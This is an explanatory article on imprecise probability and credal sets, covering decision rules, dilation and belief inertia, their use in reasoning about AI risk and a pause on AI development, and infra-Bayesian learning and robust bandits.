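# Imprecise probability and credal sets in AI-risk reasoning and safety guarantees

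## Stating beliefs as a set of probabilities and choosing by it

Imprecise probability represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It suits cases where the evidence rules out some probabilities without singling one out. For instance, a person might be sure that a coin's chance of heads lies between 28% and 70% but have no grounds for any particular figure in that range. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed the theory during the twentieth century. AI safety researchers now use it to reason about AI risk, to design agents that can learn even when none of their hypotheses is exactly true, and to prove limits on the harm an AI system can do when the model of its surroundings is uncertain.

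### Where the idea came from

Two books published in 1921 raised the problem. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where the evidence supports no particular probability. In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes observed that evidence has a weight as well as a direction. A new fact may raise or lower a probability, but either way the judgement then rests on more evidence.

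The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates Keynes's point with two coins. Someone knows that the first is fair and has watched a hundred tosses of it, but knows nothing about the second. A precise credence, a degree of belief given by a single probability, is 0.5 for both coins and so does not reflect this difference in evidence. Defenders of precise credences answer that the difference appears later, because one more toss would shift the credence for the second coin a good deal and for the first hardly at all. That is true, but it does not justify preferring to bet on the first coin today.

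In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices between bets on an urn of 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A set of distributions can fit both, with red at 1/3 in every distribution and blue ranging from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning in the set rates red at 1/3 against 0 for blue, and "not red" at 2/3 against 1/3 for "not blue".

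Researchers disagree about how much the urn proves. The pattern recurs across many experiments, though some later ones found it rarer than economists had assumed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people who choose this way are applying a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may be able to rig the odds.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued from the 1970s that even a person with perfect insight into their own mind may lack a precise credence, because the evidence leaves the matter open. He also proposed E-admissibility, one of the main rules for choosing without precise credences. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory that interprets a person's beliefs through the prices at which they would buy and sell gambles. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in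 1989 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they rank options by their worst expected value over a set of probability distributions.

### The set and its expectations

A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that it includes every weighted average of its members. Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities* that whatever is true of every distribution in the set is true of the believer. If every distribution makes snow in London more likely on New Year's Day than on Midsummer's Day, the believer is more confident of snow on New Year's Day, even though the believer has no exact probability for either.

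Write C for the set and f for a gamble, a quantity whose value depends on which outcome x occurs. Each member p gives f an ordinary expected value Eₚ(f), the sum of p(x)·f(x) over all outcomes. The lower and upper expectation are the smallest and largest of these values:

lower(f) = min { Eₚ(f) : p in C }

upper(f) = max { Eₚ(f) : p in C }

When f is worth 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the two numbers are the event's lower and upper probability. If C has only one member, the two numbers are equal, as in ordinary probability.

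In practice people build the set from interval judgements. They state a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each outcome, and the credal set consists of every distribution that satisfies all the bounds. The lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, or no distribution qualifies. Some bounds may also need tightening. If there are three outcomes and the first two each have a probability of at most 3/8, the third must have a probability of at least 2/8, even if its stated lower bound is smaller.

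Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, works through a case with a cheap blood test that can't tell group A from group B. Eight people take it: one is AB, two are O, and five are A or B. Read as probabilities, the results fix AB at 1/8 and O at 2/8, while A can be anywhere from 0 to 5/8 and B makes up the rest of the 5/8. Two treatments differ in how well they work in each group, and the expected effectiveness of each ranges from 0.425 to 0.4875. The first treatment does best if all five people are B and the second if all five are A, and they score equally only if A and B are equally common. The two intervals alone don't show this, so comparing the treatments requires keeping the full set of probabilities.

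Sets built from bounds are convex, since the average of two distributions that respect a bound respects it too. The minimum expectation over such a set lies at one of its corners, where a standard optimisation method can find it, and adding averages to a set to make it convex never changes a lower expectation. But a person who is sure that two events are independent, and of little else, cannot express that with a convex set, because averaging distributions can break independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two distributions under which events X and Y are independent, one giving each event probability 1/3 and the other 2/3. Their even average gives X and Y together a probability of 5/18, where independence would require 1/4.

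Walley interpreted the lower expectation of a bet as the highest price a person would pay for it. In Bruno de Finetti's older theory, a probability is the one fair price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* describes a relaxed version that allows two prices. For a ticket that pays 1 euro if some claim is true, a person may commit to buying at up to 30 cents and selling at 70 cents or more, with no obligation in between. The ticket's lower expectation is then 0.30, and its upper expectation, the lowest selling price, is 0.70.

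A person's beliefs can be stated as buying prices for gambles or, equivalently, as a credal set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, recovers the set from the prices as all the distributions under which each gamble's expected value is at least its buying price. The set is empty exactly when the prices commit the person to a sure loss. For example, someone who buys a ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails, at 60 cents each, loses 20 cents however the coin lands, and no distribution gives both sides a probability of at least 0.6.

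### Learning from evidence

The usual way to update a credal set is pointwise conditioning, which applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and drops any member that gave the evidence probability zero.

C after learning E = { p(· | E) : p in C and p(E) > 0 }

Suppose that the probability of a hypothesis ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and evidence arrives that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The range moves to between 0.5 and about 0.99, which seems sensible. If the range had started as the whole interval from 0 to 1, it would not have moved, because for any evidence short of proof, some probabilities in the range start so close to 0 that they stay close to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and pointed out that sets of probabilities that stop just short of complete ignorance can still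 change in response to evidence.

Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, which is called dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, a bettor knows nothing about whether a claim X is true, but a friend knows. The friend writes X on one side of a fair coin and not-X on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin's markings so that the bettor can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, every member of the bettor's set gives heads a probability of 0.5. The coin lands with X showing, so it has landed heads exactly if X is true. Each member's probability for heads therefore becomes its probability for X, and the range for heads now runs from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if not-X had shown. The standard defence is that each member was updated correctly. But free information never has negative expected value for someone with precise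 credences, and dilation puts in doubt whether this also holds for someone with a set of probabilities.

### Three rules for choosing

When the members of a credal set disagree about which option is best, expected value alone no longer settles the matter. Three rules extend it:

- **Gamma-maximin**, which economists call maxmin expected utility, chooses the option with the highest lower expectation.
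- **Maximality** rejects an option f only if some one alternative g has higher expected value under every distribution in the set, that is, if lower(g − f) is above zero.
- **E-admissibility** permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all reduce to maximising expected value when there is only one distribution. With more than one, every option that Gamma-maximin or E-admissibility selects also passes maximality, but those two rules can select entirely different options.

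The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple posed a problem in July 2026 that illustrates this. A bettor knows that a coin is more than 5 percentage points away from fair, but not in which direction or by how much. The bettor may bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair 20-sided die showing at least 12, which has probability 0.45. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

Let p be the probability of heads. The coin's possible biases lie below 0.45 or above 0.55. The credal set is closed and convex, so it also includes the values in between and runs from 0 to 1. For any p, either p or 1 − p is at least 0.5, so one of the coin bets beats the die. Someone who maximises expected value with a single p would therefore never choose the die.

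| Bet | Expected value | Lower | Upper | Gamma-maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | p | 0 | 1 | rejects | permits | permits |
| Tails | 1 − p | 0 | 1 | rejects | permits | permits |
| Die | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | picks | permits | rejects |

Gamma-maximin selects the die because its lowest expected value is 0.45, while the lowest for heads and for tails is 0. Maximality permits the die because heads loses to it when p is small and tails loses to it when p is large, so neither beats it at every p. E-admissibility excludes the die because it is never the best of the three. The 2003 conference paper *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, reached the same three verdicts for a choice between a sure payment of 0.4 and two opposite bets on an event with a probability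 between 0.25 and 0.75.

If the bettor privately tosses a second, fair coin to choose between heads and tails, the probability of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the first coin's bias. All three rules then rule out the die. Gamma-maximin does so because 0.5 is greater than the die's 0.45, and maximality does so because a single option now beats the die under every distribution, while E-admissibility had already excluded it.

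The randomised bet is E-admissible only because the credal set is convex and so contains p = 0.5, where that bet ties for best. If the set left out the values between 0.45 and 0.55, one of the plain coin bets would always be worth more than 0.55, and E-admissibility would forbid the randomised bet too.

### A coin that responds to the bet

The argument for randomising assumes that how the coin lands does not depend on what the bettor does. Troffaes states this assumption as act-state independence. Suppose instead that the coin always lands against the bet the bettor actually places. If the private toss comes up heads, the bettor bets on heads and the coin lands tails. Randomising then wins with probability 0, and the die is the best choice available.

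When one unknown p governs both coin bets, a bias that makes heads certain to lose makes tails certain to win, so the average of the two bets has a worst case of 0.5. The argument fails if the coin can respond to the bet chosen, because each bet may then meet its own worst case, and the average of those worst cases is 0. If the coin could anticipate the plan to randomise but not the result of the private toss, the worst case would still be 0.5. Al-Najjar and Weinstein saw the same suspicion behind the Ellsberg choices, that the odds may depend on the bet chosen.

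Several readers disputed the claim that a precise credence cannot represent the responsive coin. One proposed a single distribution over richer hypotheses, with all its weight on "the coin always lands opposite to the bet". The chance of winning is then 0 given a bet on either heads or tails and 0.45 given a bet on the die, and the distribution satisfies every axiom of probability. Dalrymple replied that any joint distribution, even one over richer hypotheses, still implies an overall probability of heads, and that one of the coin bets is worth at least 0.5 under that probability. Dalrymple accepted that a separate probability of heads for each possible bet is a legitimate belief under a wider definition, but said it is no longer a probability distribution over how the coin lands. Another reader answered that an agent should not act on the overall probability, because it would then ignore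 the effects of its own actions and could not foresee that driving into a building ends badly.

The readers have the stronger argument on the narrow point. Decision theorists routinely use probabilities that depend on the act, and with those, someone with precise probabilities can choose the die. Whether they should do so if the coin has already landed, with the result determined by a prediction of their bet, is a separate dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Dalrymple's reply holds against anyone who values every bet by one fixed probability of heads. A credal set is more useful to a bettor who cannot tell whether the coin responds to the bet at all and has no basis for assigning a probability to that.

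### What each rule is good for

Gamma-maximin fits a contest with an opponent, or a case where someone needs a figure to guarantee, because its lower expectation is a floor that holds under every distribution in the set. When misused, it is too cautious. If the die is replaced with one that wins 1 time in 100 and the private toss is removed, Gamma-maximin still ranks the die above either coin bet, because 0.01 is more than 0. Troffaes gives a milder example, with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays a certain 2.35. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value lies between 2.28 and 2.70. Gamma-maximin selects the certain payment, giving up as much as 0.35 to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.07. Since only the edge of the set affects the choice, a few far-fetched distributions added to be on the safe side may determine it by themselves.

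Maximality works well as a first cut, because each rejection holds under every distribution in the set, but it may reject almost nothing. It permits the die that wins 1 time in 100 as well as both coin bets, so treating every permitted option as reasonable gives little guidance. The problem gets worse when choices come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias: the first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, yet maximality, applied to each bet as it arrives, permits refusing both.

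E-admissibility permits fewer options than maximality, and each is best under at least one distribution in the set. No randomised mixture of the other options can beat such an option under every distribution. Maximality can permit an option that a mixture beats under every distribution if it compares only the unmixed options. In Troffaes's example, it permits the certain 2.35 even though drawing lots between two of the other bets gives an expected 2.40 whatever the coin's bias. But E-admissibility rules out compromises, such as an option that is a close second under every distribution. The two rules agree whenever the chooser can randomise freely over the options and the credal set is closed, so the choice between them matters most where randomising is impossible or, as with the responsive coin, gives no protection.

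## Whether to hold imprecise beliefs about AI risk, and what follows for priorities

These rules matter only to someone whose beliefs are imprecise, and researchers who set priorities for AI safety disagree about whether theirs should be. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) argues that imprecision is often reasonable, using a vignette by Nicolas Macé. Someone wants to know whether working to pause AI development would lower existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) or raise it. A pause could give safety research time to catch up and institutions time to prepare. But it could also come too early, when models are still too different from the dangerous ones for the research to carry over, or careful developers might obey it while reckless ones caught up.

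After long thought, the person in the vignette can't say which effect is more likely, but doesn't think the two are equally likely either. A small piece of new evidence can show the difference between these attitudes. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. If the count rose to 40,000, someone who had judged the question to be exactly 50:50 should lean towards a pause, but someone with no idea how to weigh the considerations arguably should not.

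For example, suppose a pause either lowers the risk by one percentage point or raises it by one, and let q be the probability that it lowers the risk. The expected reduction, in percentage points, is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If q ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected reduction ranges from −0.2 to 0.4. If new evidence shifts the range for q to 0.42–0.72, the expected reduction could still be positive or negative.

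In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find all those digits silly, so Clifton concludes that almost everyone already accepts some imprecision and the only open question is how much. A commenter replied that 0.5 is also a precise number, and that hardly any decision depends on the difference. This is a fair objection to the rain example, since rounding in the third decimal place seldom changes which option is best. The case for imprecision about AI has to show that the range of probabilities is wide, which the rain example can't do.

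### When every option is permitted

With q between 0.4 and 0.7, maximality permits campaigning for a pause, campaigning against one or doing neither, because no option is better than another at every value of q in that range. Philosophers use the term cluelessness for this predicament, in which someone who cares about all the consequences of an action has no basis for ranking the options.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that the problem affects even the choices between charities that look easiest. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets at about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life this way costs roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant one wish to a critically ill child. Judged by direct effects, the nets are clearly better. But saving children also changes population size,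 though studies disagree about whether it rises or falls, and population affects the environment, economic growth and the pace of invention. Any of these might slightly alter the chance of human extinction.

Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, a change of one part in ten quadrillion matters as much as one child's life. Mogensen holds that no one's evidence fixes probabilities that finely, so a reasonable credal set will include some distributions that favour Make-A-Wish, and maximality then permits either donation. He extends this doubt to work on existential risk itself, including risk from AI, because he thinks we lack good evidence that such work achieves its aim.

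Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set must be this wide and that the argument rests largely on intuition. It also depends on maximality, which he defends only as a rule that nobody has shown to be wrong. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* questions even that defence, and explores whether a credal set might support verdicts on which not all its members agree.

Some philosophers take the conclusion as proof that the beliefs behind it are wrong. DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible advice about everyday aims, since no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into a road safer than using the pavement. On this view, the trouble comes from trying to weigh every consequence for everyone, for all time. A person may then choose between the permitted options on other grounds, such as a duty not to harm. This answers the objection, but people who work on AI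 risk because of its long-run stakes lose their reason for doing so.

### A sure gain refused

A different objection looks at what imprecise believers do with money. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses his pair of opposite bets on a claim H to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. The bettor knows that both offers are coming, one straight after the other, and that no new evidence will arrive in between. With p as the probability of H, the expected values are:

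Bet A (lose 10 if H, otherwise win 15): 15 − 25p

Bet B (win 15 if H, otherwise lose 10): 25p − 10

Bet A has a positive expected value when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4, so anyone with a precise credence accepts at least one. If p instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the lower expectation is −5 for A and −7.5 for B. An agent that applies Gamma-maximin to each bet separately therefore refuses both and misses the certain gain of 5 from accepting both.

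One repair is to bet as if p were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that a ticket paying $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too weak to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is also too weak to support that price.

Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that gamma-maximin does better once the agent looks ahead. An agent that already holds A will add B, because the pair pays 5 for certain while A alone has a minimum expected value of −5. An agent that has refused A will also refuse B and end with nothing. An agent that foresees both outcomes therefore accepts A and then B.

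Maximality still permits an agent who looks ahead to refuse both bets in turn. The agent can avoid this by applying maximality to whole plans, since accepting both bets beats refusing both by 5 under every distribution. A July 2026 forum post, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, summarises Elga's answer, which concerns a bettor called Sally who cares only about money. When Sally considers B, the money at stake and her beliefs are the same whether or not she has just refused A. A rule that forbids her to refuse B only if she has refused A therefore depends on something she doesn't care about. A commenter replied that Sally can accept A at the start, which guarantees that she won't refuse both.

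Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same reasoning would prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets. Still, Elga's example supports a practical warning that a funder who judges grants one at a time by maximality could turn down two that are together certain to do good.

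### Evidence that widens the range

Dilation raises a doubt about learning. In Roger White's example of the painted coin, let x be a member's probability for X. X shows either if the coin lands heads and X is true or if it lands tails and X is false, so:

p(heads | X shows) = ½x / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x

If not-X shows, the answer is 1 − x, so a bettor who knows nothing about X ends up with the whole range from 0 to 1 whether X or not-X shows.

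White objected that a bettor who knows this in advance should already have the whole range. The usual reply is that the two possible results share a range but are different states of belief. In one, heads is true exactly when X is true, and in the other, exactly when X is false. Each member's two possible updated probabilities for heads also average to its initial probability, since ½x + ½(1 − x) = 0.5, so each member is consistent.

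This can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the bettor can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 on heads, and must decide after the toss. Without looking at the coin, the bettor expects to gain 0.1. After looking, the lower expectation is −0.4, so a bettor who follows Gamma-maximin refuses the ticket. If they foresaw this, they would pay nearly 0.1 not to look. Under maximality, as Mogensen notes, avoiding free information is sometimes permitted but never required. A bettor who could commit beforehand to buying the ticket whatever the coin showed would keep the expected gain of 0.1. Infra-Bayesianism uses a different update partly to keep agents consistent with such plans.

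Research on AI risk can be of little use even if it doesn't dilate anyone's beliefs (make them less precise). DiGiovanni points out that someone might study the tractable questions about how AI could escape control and still not know whether a pause would help, because the answer also depends on the intractable ones.

### Ranges that never narrow

Belief inertia, in which a range of credences does not change whatever the evidence, is the more serious problem for AI risk, where people would like their ranges to narrow as evidence comes in. Someone who starts with every possible view about a coin's bias and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses still has a credence in heads that spans everything between 0 and 1. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that excluding the most extreme views is not enough to solve the problem.

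The proof uses beta distributions, a standard family of beliefs about a coin's bias. Each is described by two positive numbers, a and b, which act like counts of heads and tails already seen. The probability of heads starts at a/(a + b), and after y heads in n tosses it becomes (a + y)/(a + b + n). If a = 1,700 and b = 8,300, the probability starts at 0.17 and rises only to 0.20 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If a and b are larger but in the same ratio, the same tosses move it even less. For any value in the starting range and any run of tosses, some permitted distribution ends up at that value, so the range never becomes narrower than it started.

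Limiting stubbornness solves this problem. If a + b is always 100 and a runs from 1 to 99, the range for heads starts at 0.01 to 0.99, and the same 1,000 tosses narrow it to about 0.46 to 0.54. But someone had to choose the limit of 100, because it did not come from the evidence. Vallinder's main point is that a person who lets evidence alone decide which distributions belong in the set will start with maximally wide beliefs about almost everything and learn almost nothing. To learn, imprecise believers have to choose their starting set partly subjectively, which weakens their objection that precise credences are arbitrary. The objection still has some force, because choosing a limit commits a person to less than choosing one distribution does.

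Another solution is to change the update rule. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) examined a rule called Alpha Cut, which drops any distribution that gave the evidence less than a chosen fraction of the highest probability any distribution gave it. This rule can learn even from total ignorance. In simulated betting on coins of unknown bias, however, Alpha Cut with the fraction set at 0.75 earned no more than pointwise conditioning. A bettor with one precise distribution that initially treated all biases as equally likely did as well as both on nearly fair coins and better on heavily biased ones.

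After 8 heads in 9 tosses, the precise bettor gives heads a probability of about 0.82, while the pointwise conditioner's range is still 0.08 to 0.98. If a bet on heads costs 0.7 and pays 1, the precise bettor takes it. The imprecise bettor, who gives the best expectation three times the weight of the worst, bets on tails instead. Alpha Cut also suffers from inertia. An agent who uses it and starts from total ignorance has a range of 0.75 to 1 after one head, and the same range after 200 heads in a row.

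Peden and colleagues found a rival method, Calibration, more promising, and describe a general trade-off in which wider sets of probabilities express ignorance better but lead to worse bets. The result counts against imprecision where the same kind of event repeats and feedback comes quickly. It is less informative about a pause on AI, which can't be repeated many times.

### Best guesses and the forecasting record

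Many people who forecast for a living, or who fund work based on forecasts, prefer a single number to a range. One participant in the forum exchange *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* says that a forecaster who answers "10 to 40%" should either combine the analysis into one figure, perhaps 30%, or say under what conditions each end applies. If the forecaster did neither, the participant would take the midpoint, 25%.

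Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats cluelessness as having fragile credences, which further evidence could easily shift. On this view, people still have best guesses and should use them. Lewis notes that precise estimates in geopolitical forecasting beat chance even on questions that seem too uncertain to predict, and expects guesses about which actions do good to beat chance too.

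DiGiovanni replies that an imprecise forecast is not a precise one picked at random, so showing that precise forecasts beat chance doesn't show that they beat imprecise ones. A second reply is that there isn't always a neutral way to average a range. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, the chance of a side under half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. A third reply is that a guess someone gives only under pressure need not be what they believe. This reply seems weaker, because a funder is also under pressure to decide where money goes.

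These arguments can now be compared with a record of AI forecasts. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts of AI capabilities at the end of 2026 were also too low.

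The size of the errors varied by benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. It also reports that forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

Such records can show whether forecasts are calibrated and whether they tend to be too high or too low. If most errors fall on the same side, forecasters can adjust their next estimates. Todd suggests doing this with company leaders' predictions, since what they said would take six months took between six and 18. But the records can't show that beliefs ought to be precise. An interval that lay wholly below the outcome was as wrong as a single low number, and an interval from 0 to 100% would have been right every time but useless.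 Forecasts of benchmark scores can also be checked within months, while the long-run effect of a pause may never become clear enough to score. If anything, Todd's findings should make people slower to assume that skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI.

### Setting aside what no one can judge

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to act despite cluelessness, called bracketing. It builds on the common intuition that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the rest. Suppose that a bed net does 1 unit of good now and that its effect on the far future lies anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. The total runs from −999 to 1,001, so maximality permits either giving the net or withholding it. Bracketing sets aside the far-future effect and recommends giving the net.

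Bracketing needs a principled way to decide which consequences to drop together, and critics doubt that it has one. Suppose an act gives someone a snack and almost certainly causes someone else a later injury that outweighs the snack. It also has a tiny chance of bringing about a lasting dystopia and a tiny chance of preventing one. If the two dystopian effects are grouped, their combined value is unclear, so they drop out and the act is judged bad because of the injury. If they are assessed separately, one is clearly bad and the other clearly good, so neither drops out and the act's overall value is as unclear as before.

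Setting aside effects whose direction is unclear also has an awkward result for AI. Someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development raises or lowers existential risk would judge it by its nearer effects, such as lost products or protected jobs, even though existential risk was the reason for considering a pause.

### Checks for a particular decision

An analyst need not settle these questions before every decision, because an imprecise belief often makes no difference to the choice. The analyst should first state the range and what fixed its ends, because widening a range "to be safe" can create cluelessness by itself. The analyst should then find the value at which the ranking changes. In the pause example that value is q = 0.5, which lies inside the range of 0.4 to 0.7. If a successful pause cut the risk by two points and a failed one still raised it by one, the expected reduction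 would be 3q − 1. The ranking would then change at q = 1/3, which is below the whole range, so pausing would rank higher under every member of the set.

If the ranking changes within the range, the analyst should say which rule they used to choose between the options. With the original numbers, Gamma-maximin favours campaigning neither for nor against a pause, because the lowest expected value across the range is 0 for doing neither, −0.2 for supporting a pause and −0.4 for opposing one. A best guess of 0.55 favours supporting a pause. Bracketing bases the decision on the nearer effects. A recommendation that reports only "support a pause" doesn't show which rule the analyst used, and a reader who shares the analyst's whole range of beliefs could still reasonably reject it.

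## Infra-Bayesianism, a method of learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

An AI system that acts in the same surroundings for months has to learn from them. Most theories of learning assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism for learners that can't meet this assumption. It developed from Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that approaches AI alignment through the mathematics of learning, according to Brittany Gelb's introduction *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

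### Why the true hypothesis is out of reach

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives the basic reason why a learner may have no hypothesis that is exactly true. A learner can only use hypotheses that it has the computing power to evaluate. If the world is more complex than the learner, none of those hypotheses describes it exactly. The real world is always more complex than the learner, because it contains the learner and may contain other agents that are more complex still.

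An agent may have no true hypothesis about another agent, even in a simple game. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a natural class that avoids this is an open problem, known as the grain of truth problem.

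A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false can reject one that is partly right and lose the correct part with it. Suppose every second bit in a stream is 0 and the other bits follow a process too complex to model. Under one hypothesis, every second bit is 0 and each of the others has a 99% chance of being 1. Under a rival, every bit has a 90% chance of being 0. If the other bits are mostly 0, the learner soon favours the rival, which gives each pair of zeros a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.01 under the first hypothesis. The learner then gives every second bit about a 10% chance of being 1, although those bits are always 0.

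An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the regularity and leave the rest open. In this example, the hypothesis is the credal set of all distributions over streams in which every second bit is 0. The agent applies Gamma-maximin to whole policies (plans for what to do after any sequence of observations), choosing the one with the best worst case. An agent with several such hypotheses can also assign them ordinary probabilities, perhaps favouring simpler ones, and update those probabilities by a version of Bayes' rule.

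Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, since what some hypothesis claims must still be true, even if it leaves things out. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true but guarantees almost nothing, so the method helps only if the agent has a true hypothesis informative enough to act on.

The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about the environment and requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this often takes too much computation, even for simple prediction tasks. Agnostic learning also usually needs too much data in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

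### An update that keeps the unrealised branches

Pointwise conditioning can make an agent abandon a good plan, as it did for the bettor with the painted coin. Kosoy and Appel's remedy attaches two extra numbers to each distribution. An a-measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. It values a quantity f at

a(f) = λ·E_μ(f) + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that is closed and convex, like a credal set. The value of a quantity f is the lowest a(f) over all a-measures a in the set. The scales and offsets must give the constant 0 a value of 0 and the constant 1 a value of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

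When the agent observes an event L, each a-measure keeps only the part of its distribution in which L occurs, so its scale is multiplied by the probability it assigned to L. The expected return from the outcomes in which L does not occur is added to the offset.

For example, suppose that event L has probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under another. If L doesn't occur, the return is 1. If L occurs, the agent must choose between act R, which returns 0 under the first distribution and 0.6 under the second, and act S, which returns 0.5 under both. Before the agent knows whether L will occur, a plan to choose R has an expected return of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 under the first distribution and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 under the second. A plan to choose S has expected returns of 0.9 and 0.6, so R has the better worst case, at 0.68 compared with 0.6.

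| Stage | Act | First distribution | Second distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before L | R | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Before L | S | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After L, pointwise conditioning | R | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After L, pointwise conditioning | S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After L, infra-Bayesian update | R | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After L, infra-Bayesian update | S | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If L then occurs, pointwise conditioning reverses the preference. The infra-Bayesian update instead gives the first a-measure a scale of 0.2 and an offset of 0.8, and the second a scale of 0.8 and an offset of 0.2. The worst cases are still 0.68 for R and 0.6 for S. To renormalise, the agent subtracts 0.2, the lowest value the set now gives to a return of 0, and divides by 0.8, the difference between 0.2 and the lowest value the set gives to a return of 1. The results are 0.6 for R and 0.5 for S, so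 the agent keeps to its plan.

The scales also record evidence that pointwise conditioning discards. After renormalisation, the first distribution has a scale of 0.25 and the second a scale of 1, because L was four times as likely under the second.

A critic can object that the choice depends on a return the agent can no longer receive. If the return when L fails were 0 instead of 1, the agent would choose S both before and after L, although the payoffs it could still receive would be the same. The defence is that an agent whose preferences don't reverse has no reason to give up any return to avoid information. With the painted coin, a bettor who had planned to buy the ticket whichever claim showed would still buy it after seeing X. But one who had planned to refuse the ticket if not-X showed would refuse it after X too. The update keeps the agent consistent with its plan, but how good the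 plan is still depends on how the agent chose it.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

An agent also needs to find out which of its hypotheses is true. Kosoy and others study how fast it can do so in the robust bandit, a game that needs only credal sets. The game extends the classic bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts.

At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows. The hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. In each round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it and collects the reward. The adversary may choose differently every time and may react to what the learner has done. The guaranteed value V* is the highest lower expectation of reward that any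 arm offers under h*. After T rounds,

regret = T·V* − expected total reward

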